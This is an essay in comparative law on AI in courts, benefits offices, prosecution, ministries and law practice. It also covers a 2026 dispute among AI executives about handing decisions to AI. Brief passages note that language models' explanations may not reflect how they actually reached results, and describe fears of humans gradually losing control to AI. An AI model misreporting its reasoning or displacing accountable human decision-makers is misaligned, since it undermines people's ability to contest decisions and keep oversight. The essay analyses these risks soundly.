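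CEPEJ's guidelines recommend that courts introduce AI in phases, with transcription and data extraction early, research and summaries later, and proposed drafts last, only in highly standardised procedures. Under the guidelines, courts should begin with pilots in payment orders, small claims and similar matters where all the evidence is documentary, so the tenant's case, with its two witnesses, would not qualify. CEPEJ rules out fully automated judgments and delegating legal reasoning or the assessment of evidence to AI. Adoption has been less orderly in practice, with 46 per cent of the states that responded to CEPEJ's October 2025 survey reporting generative AI in their courts. About three quarters of those used off-the-shelf products such as Copilot or ChatGPT.

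| Use | The two conventions | EU AI Act | CEPEJ | Spain | Quebec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical work | Allowed (strong analogy) | Not high-risk | Allowed, in the early phases | Allowed with official tools | Some tasks, but no transcription yet |
| Research and summaries | Allowed if the judge checks (strong analogy) | Plain search is not high-risk; applying sources to the facts is | Allowed with checking | Allowed with official tools | Descriptive summaries and fixed sources only |
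| Drafting reasons after deciding | Allowed if the grounds are the judge's (strong analogy) | High-risk, but style editing is exempt | Pilots in standardised cases | Allowed with full review | Advised against, except for description |
| Assessing evidence or proposing an outcome | Open | High-risk | Evidence not delegable; draft proposals in standardised cases | Drafts allowed, delegation forbidden | Advised against |
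| Deciding, with a judge who signs | Probable violation (strong analogy) | High-risk; preamble keeps the final decision human | Ruled out | Forbidden | Ruled out |
| Deciding alone | Probable violation (open if a statute allows it) | Preamble keeps the final decision human | Ruled out | Forbidden | Ruled out |

Several other instruments state a similar principle more briefly. Article 15 of Italy's Law 132 of 2025 reserves to the judge every decision on the interpretation and application of the law, on facts and evidence, and on the ruling itself. Colombia's Acuerdo PCSJA24-12243, the guidance that the Constitutional Court ordered in T-323, also reserves these decisions to the judge. The UNESCO guidelines of December 2025 contain fifteen principles, which the law firm Marval's *UNESCO Sets Guidelines for AI Use in Courts* describes as meant to keep AI from undermining essential principles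 of law. Margaret Satterthwaite also insisted on a human judge in her 2025 report as UN special rapporteur.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI does not classify judicial uses of AI. It requires states that join it to protect judicial independence and access to justice, and to make enough information available for people to contest decisions that AI has substantially influenced. This information could help the tenant more than another ban on delegation would, because she cannot invoke a ban without knowing what the judge did.

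Brazil and England leave judges more freedom. Under Resolution 615/2025 of Brazil's National Council of Justice, a tool that drafts supporting text on the judge's instructions is low-risk. Courts may also use tools that weigh evidence or apply the law to concrete facts, but these are high-risk and need closer supervision. *Courts and Tribunals Judiciary issues refreshed guidance on use of AI*, published by Local Government Lawyer, reports that judges in England and Wales have access to Microsoft's Copilot Chat. Their guidance recommends against using AI for legal analysis, or for research they cannot verify, but does not forbid either.

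### Stricter than the conventions, and looser

Spain's ban on outside tools is stricter than Article 6 of the European Convention. If the judge in the tenant's case pasted her own finished reasons into a public chatbot to improve the grammar, she would break the instruction and perhaps data protection law, but the tenant would still have had a fair trial. Quebec goes further and does not let judges use AI even to correct the language of draft judgments. Canada has joined neither convention, so its judges do not have to reconcile the two. These rules protect confidentiality and public trust as well as fairness, so not every breach shows that a judge delegated the decision.

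CEPEJ's rule on disclosure is also stricter. It gives parties the right to know which parts of a judgment AI helped produce, whereas *Krčmář* covers only material that could influence the decision, and *Marc-Antoine* keeps internal working documents secret. Under CEPEJ's rule, the judge would have to mention that a model wrote the history of the proceedings. She could do so in one sentence, but her disclosure would make another judge's silence more conspicuous.

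Spain's instruction does not require disclosure to the parties, and English guidance does not generally require it either. In Brazil, a judge may choose whether to mention AI in the judgment, but the court's internal system must automatically record its use in drafting. A judge who treated the Spanish or English rules as complete could disclose less than Strasbourg case law requires. For example, a Spanish judge could comply with the instruction, yet take a fact about damp from an official tool and never show it to the landlord. The instruction would not excuse her, because ordinary procedural law and Article 6 still apply.

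The AI Act has the least restrictive text. Its list of prohibited practices does not mention automated judgments, and the sentence reserving the final decision to humans is in the preamble, which explains the law but does not create a duty by itself. The Act also leaves transcription outside the high-risk category, even though an error in a transcript may affect someone's rights. However, according to its preamble, classifying a system as high-risk does not make its use lawful under other laws, so a government could not cite the Act before the European Court of Human Rights as permission for an AI judge.

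Rules that restrict judges can also weaken their independence. Until the AI Act fully applies, Italy's Ministry of Justice must authorise AI testing and use in the ordinary courts, which gives the executive a say over what judges may consult. In Spain, the judicial council audits the tools that the justice administrations supply, which is a better arrangement in light of *Parlov-Tkalčić*. CEPEJ's guidelines would let judges opt out of AI suggestions and depart from them without having to explain why. Yet the same guidelines recommend that procedural law determine when a system runs, so that judges need not activate it. If a proposed judgment appeared automatically in every tenancy file, a judge who didn't want to see it would have to opt out before opening the file. Spain's rule that a draft appears only when the judge asks for one protects the judge better.

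## What the guarantees imply for AI in other accountable roles

Judges decide only a small share of the questions that seriously affect people's lives. Officials grant or refuse benefits, prosecutors bring charges, ministers award contracts, and lawyers advise people on whether to challenge these decisions. All of them can use AI, usually under looser rules than judges. No treaty guarantees an independent and impartial benefits officer, but courts have extended some of the guarantees behind the right to a judge to decisions made by others.

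### Guarantees outside the courtroom

In December 1990 unions in Panama held a march and a one-day strike. At the same time, a former police chief escaped from custody and seized the police headquarters, and the government accused the strikers of supporting him. Parliament soon passed a law, backdated to the day of the march, under which public bodies dismissed 270 workers without a prior hearing. When the workers sued, the Supreme Court checked the dismissals against that law and did not examine what each worker had done.

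In *Baena Ricardo et al. v. Panama* (2001), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights found that both the dismissals and the court proceedings had violated Article 8 of the American Convention. An administration that punishes people must give them due process, even when it has discretion. In *Claude Reyes*, the Court applied Article 8(1) to a decision that was not a punishment, a Chilean committee's refusal to release information about a logging project. It held that an administrative body need not offer the guarantees specific to a court, but must offer those that keep its decisions from being arbitrary.

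These guarantees include the duties to give reasons and to examine the claim. In *Barbani Duarte et al. v. Uruguay* (2011), the Court found a violation because the central bank had rejected savers' claims without fully examining their argument that they had never validly agreed to a transfer of their money. An official who adopts a model's finding without looking at the claimant's evidence would make the same mistake.

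Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a later court with full jurisdiction can usually correct such defects. EU law requires more of the administration itself. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people the right to be heard, to see their file and to receive reasons. It binds only EU institutions, but the Court of Justice treats similar duties as general principles that national authorities must respect when they apply EU law.

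Ministers do not have to be independent and impartial in the way judges do. In *Alconbury* (2001), British developers complained that the minister who wrote planning policy also decided individual planning cases. The House of Lords agreed that he was not an independent and impartial tribunal, but it upheld the system because the courts could review his decisions. The judges reasoned that in a democracy, policy should be made by people who answer to Parliament. If a minister let an AI model choose the policy, the exemption from impartiality would remain, but much of the reason for it would no longer apply.

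Of the guarantees, the requirement that an identifiable person make the decision has the weakest legal basis outside the courts. Since *Carltona* (1943), English law has let officials decide in a minister's name because the minister answers to Parliament for what they do. German law lets an authority issue a fully automated decision without an official's name if legislation allows it and the decision involves no discretion. In both systems, someone must answer for the decision but need not have made it.

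### Who decided on the loan

A German woman, whom the Court of Justice calls OQ, applied for a loan, and the lender refused after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for her data. It told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

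Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It makes exceptions where a contract requires the decision, legislation authorises it with safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. A German court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether calculating a credit score could itself be such a decision. In *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), generally known as *SCHUFA*, the CJEU held that it could if the score plays "a determining role" in granting credit. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

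The Court also considered what would follow if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had not made a decision, and the bank could not explain the score because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The judgment offers a practical test of who really decided, based on what happens to the output across many cases. If a score almost always settles the result, whoever produced it has decided, whatever the formal division of work. In *Terra Woningen*, by contrast, the Strasbourg Court looked at a single case and asked whether the judge had examined the disputed point. A pattern across cases is much easier to prove than a judge's failure to examine a point in one case. But an applicant before the Strasbourg Court could not simply rely on such a pattern, because in *Van de Hurk* that Court drew no conclusion from the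 farmers' low success rate.

Patterns of agreement can also mislead, because even a careful official will nearly always agree with an accurate tool. A commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling rests on the German court's factual finding about how banks behave. It remains unclear how often a bank would have to depart from the score to count as the decision-maker.

The GDPR also applies to civil courts, although data protection authorities may not supervise them when they are judging. If a court's judges adopt a model's proposals in nearly every case, a litigant in an EU country could therefore try to argue that the proposal itself was a prohibited automated decision. Such a complaint would rest on the court's general practice rather than on what one judge did in one case.

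### What an explanation has to contain

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. Her score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court held that the agency had not given her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment, and the court enforcing this ruling asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to do.

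A credit agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person it assessed can understand which of her data it used and how. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, adds that handing over an algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the agency claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much she may see.

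The words "actually applied" set a demanding standard for language models, because their explanations do not always reflect how they reached a result. An operator can more reliably state how different data would have changed the result, because it can run the system again with that data.

### A benefit refused by a score

Suppose a city pays housing benefit to people who live alone. It buys a model that uses address records, energy bills and bank data to estimate the probability that a claimant has an undeclared partner. If the estimate is above 80 per cent, the system recommends refusal, and an official confirms or rejects the recommendation. Last year officials confirmed 1,980 of 2,000 recommended refusals. One claimant's brother works abroad and has his post sent to her flat. The model estimates an 86 per cent probability that she has an undeclared partner, and the official confirms the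 refusal.

Under *SCHUFA*, a confirmation rate of 99 per cent suggests that the model made the decision. The city would then need legislation that authorises automated refusals and gives claimants at least the rights to have a person intervene, to state their view and to contest the result. Under a useful rule of this kind in German social law, authorities may automate benefit decisions if nothing in the case calls for an official, but they must consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automated procedure would miss. This would cover a letter about the brother's post.

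After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the city or its supplier would have to tell her that the address records counted against her and, ideally, that her result would have been 35 per cent without them. Dushi, in *Human Rights in the Era of Automated Decision Making and Predictive Technologies*, cites the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt's view that opaque systems make the right to contest a decision unworkable. This explanation would remove much of that difficulty, because the claimant would know she has to prove where her brother lives. In the Americas she could also rely on *Claude Reyes* for written reasons, and in Europe on *Tsfayo* for a full court review.

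The city might reply that its officials read every file and that the model is good. It could test this by adding files with deliberately wrong scores to the officials' work and counting how many they catch. If they catch most of them, the 99 per cent is reassuring. If they catch one in ten, the human check is a formality, and the human intervention that people have a right to should come from someone who has more time and cannot see the score.

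Systems that only select people for investigation are harder to classify. In 2020 the Hague District Court struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a system the Dutch state used to flag possible welfare fraud, mainly because outsiders could not check how the system worked. The court relied on the right to private life and left open whether a risk report was itself an automated decision. Since *SCHUFA*, the answer would depend on how investigators use the reports.

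Insisting on a human decision can also hurt the person it is meant to protect. In *Pintarich v. Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to settle his debt, including interest, for a lump sum. The tax office later demanded the interest. By two votes to one, the Federal Court held that the letter was not a binding decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of waiving the interest. A government that sends automated letters should not be able to disown the favourable ones on the ground that no official considered them.

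### Prosecutors

A prosecutor is a party to the trial, so Article 6 of the European Convention does not require the impartiality it requires of a judge. The accused will get a judge later, but may lose a job over the charge long before being acquitted. EU law gives some protection at the charging stage. Article 11 of the 2016 directive on data protection in law enforcement prohibits solely automated decisions with adverse legal effects, unless legislation authorises them and provides at least for human intervention. If a model recommended charges and prosecutors followed it almost every time, a defendant could cite *SCHUFA* by analogy.

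The requirements become stricter when a prosecutor does a judge's work. Article 5(3) of the European Convention requires the state to bring an arrested person promptly before a judge or another officer with judicial power. In *Schiesser v. Switzerland* (1979), the Strasbourg Court held that this officer must personally hear the detainee and be able to order release. In *Moulin v. France* (2010), it found that French prosecutors did not qualify because they lacked independence from the executive and from the parties. Using a model to recommend detention would not make a prosecutor qualify, and the model could not replace the hearing.

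### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella to his new cabinet. According to the Associated Press's *Albania's prime minister appoints an AI-generated 'minister' to tackle corruption* (2025), the government had launched Diella with Microsoft's help earlier that year as an assistant on its online services platform. Rama wanted it to keep corruption out of public contracts.

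The legal documents give Diella a smaller role than the announcement did. JavaNews' *Nuk është funksionar, por platformë AI* (2026) reports that two presidential decrees made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". They did not appoint Diella to any office. When the government played a speech by the avatar in parliament, it therefore had to use Rama's speaking time, as he explained in Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*.

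Thirty-nine opposition deputies asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the relevant parts of the decrees, arguing that the president had created a ministry without a constitutional basis. The court dismissed the request by a majority on 8 October 2026. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) reproduces the court's statement, which says that using a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers, responsibility or accountability. That principle applies well beyond this case.

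The request failed because the court lacked jurisdiction. The court can review general rules, but the decrees addressed only the prime minister. It can settle disputes over powers between state bodies, but the deputies were not a party to one. It can review whether an office-holder was eligible, but there was no office-holder. The court's full reasons, published on 9 November, describe Diella as an AI program without legal capacity, used as an instrument for processing procurement data. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) adds that the rules on who may become a minister therefore did not apply. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, would have annulled the provisions as unconstitutional.

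The ruling makes clear that Rama answers for Diella, but it does not address who actually picks the winning bid. If officials sign whatever ranking the system produces, the practice would seem to violate the principle against transferring public powers, even though the decrees are valid. A losing bidder would have to raise this in an ordinary procurement case. *SCHUFA* would be of little direct use, because Albania is not an EU member and the GDPR protects people rather than companies. The bidder could still ask for reasons and a real examination of the bid, which *Claude Reyes* requires of administrative bodies in the Americas.

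Even if the machine is neutral, people still control it. Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI* reports lawsuits and corruption investigations involving Diella's creators. Anyone who could adjust how the system ranks bids would find it easier to favour a company than would an official whose colleagues read the same file.

### Lawyers and improper delegation

A lawyer's job is to take the client's side, and the opposing party cannot demand reasons from them. Lawyers owe their duties mainly to the client and the court. But a client who pays for a lawyer's judgment and gets an AI model's instead has a complaint similar to that of a party whose judge signed a draft written by a chatbot.

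In *Trazabilidad, validación humana y uso defendible de inteligencia artificial y agentes* (2026), Jorge Eduardo Peralta, an Argentine consultant on AI in law, proposes a three-part test for separating legitimate assistance from improper delegation. First, the lawyer must be able to reconstruct which system was used, for what task, on what material, with which sources, under what limits and with what human involvement. Second, the lawyer must have checked the substance, including the sources, facts, law and any omissions; correcting the style does not count. Third, the lawyer must be able to justify the process to a client, court or disciplinary body and show that the result is still the lawyer's own work.

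Peralta wants deeper review as the tool gets closer to the core of legal judgment, such as choosing the main argument of a case or assessing evidence. He also argues that AI agents, which can search files and use tools on their own, need stricter control, because a bad source can distort the work before the lawyer sees any text. Argentine courts have so far dealt with cruder failures. In *Acevedo c/ Cáceres* (2025), an appeal cited non-existent precedents, and a court in Morón treated the appeal as abandoned and informed the lawyer's professional association.

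The test is useful because a text without errors can still fail it. Its weakness is that the record can show when a lawyer opened and filed a draft, but not what the lawyer thought about in between. The test would also be hard to apply to judges unchanged, because a lawyer can explain the process to the client in confidence, whereas a judge who explained everything to the parties would give up the secrecy of deliberation. But an opponent and a judge will look for mistakes in a lawyer's brief, while a judgment may get no such scrutiny, so if the two standards differ, the one for judges should be stricter.

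### The dispute among AI companies

In November 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies argued in public about how many decisions people should hand to machines. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that many people inside Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, think humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Supporters argue that once a system demonstrably prevents more deaths than any person could, refusing to use it becomes irrational or even unethical, and they compare it with self-driving cars.

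Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Critics of the view attributed to Anthropic fear that each sensible handover makes the next one easier, until people have lost control without choosing to.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, but Axios stood by its story. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he opposes letting AI govern society but distinguishes this from letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He compared AI governance to autocracy, which would be wrong even if it were efficient. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building the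 same products. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, sided with him against the slogans.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks. Some of those remarks fit his distinction well enough. In February he said society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, which can be read as a statement about tasks. He has also said people should stay in charge of many decisions even if they decide worse. An idea in his 2024 essay is harder to reconcile with the distinction. He described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, though he added that the criteria could derive from human values.

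Altman had called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", and Amodei used the same phrase about handing governance to AI, so the two camps agree on more than their quarrel suggests. Amodei has a point that "human control" means little until someone specifies which decisions it covers. His own distinction is similarly unclear, because much of government consists of tasks. Estimating whether a claimant lives alone and ranking bids for a road are both tasks, but each can determine who receives a benefit or a contract. Under *SCHUFA*, a company that performs only the calculation may still be making the decision. Accident statistics go further towards justifying a car that brakes by itself than accuracy statistics would for a benefits system, because the car does not rule on anybody's claim.

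### Whether courts are a special case

A defender of automation can accept everything the Strasbourg Court requires of judges and still deny that those requirements matter much elsewhere. On this view, courts are the last resort when other decisions go wrong, so they need guarantees that a benefits office does not. An agency that automates its routine work can answer in a day instead of four months, and a wrong answer in a day that can be challenged in court may be better than a right one that arrives after the claimant has lost the flat. The Strasbourg Court accepted a similar argument about minor offences in *Öztürk*.

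This objection is largely right about independence, oral hearings and the personal involvement of a senior decision-maker in each case. It is much weaker on the need for reasons and for a person with the power to change the result, because later court review depends on both. A claimant who does not know why the system refused her cannot tell whether a court case is worth bringing. If no official can reverse mistakes, even obvious ones have to go to court, and much of the time that automation saved is lost.

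Efficiency is also a better reason for automating some decisions than others. Of 10,000 benefit claims, software might identify 7,500 that plainly meet the conditions. It could pay those at once and send the other 2,500 to officials, who would then have more time for each. No claimant would lose anything through an automated decision alone. The public would bear the cost of claims paid in error, and the agency might later want the money back. After Robodebt, it is hard to deny that a demand for repayment needs a human decision as much as a refusal does.
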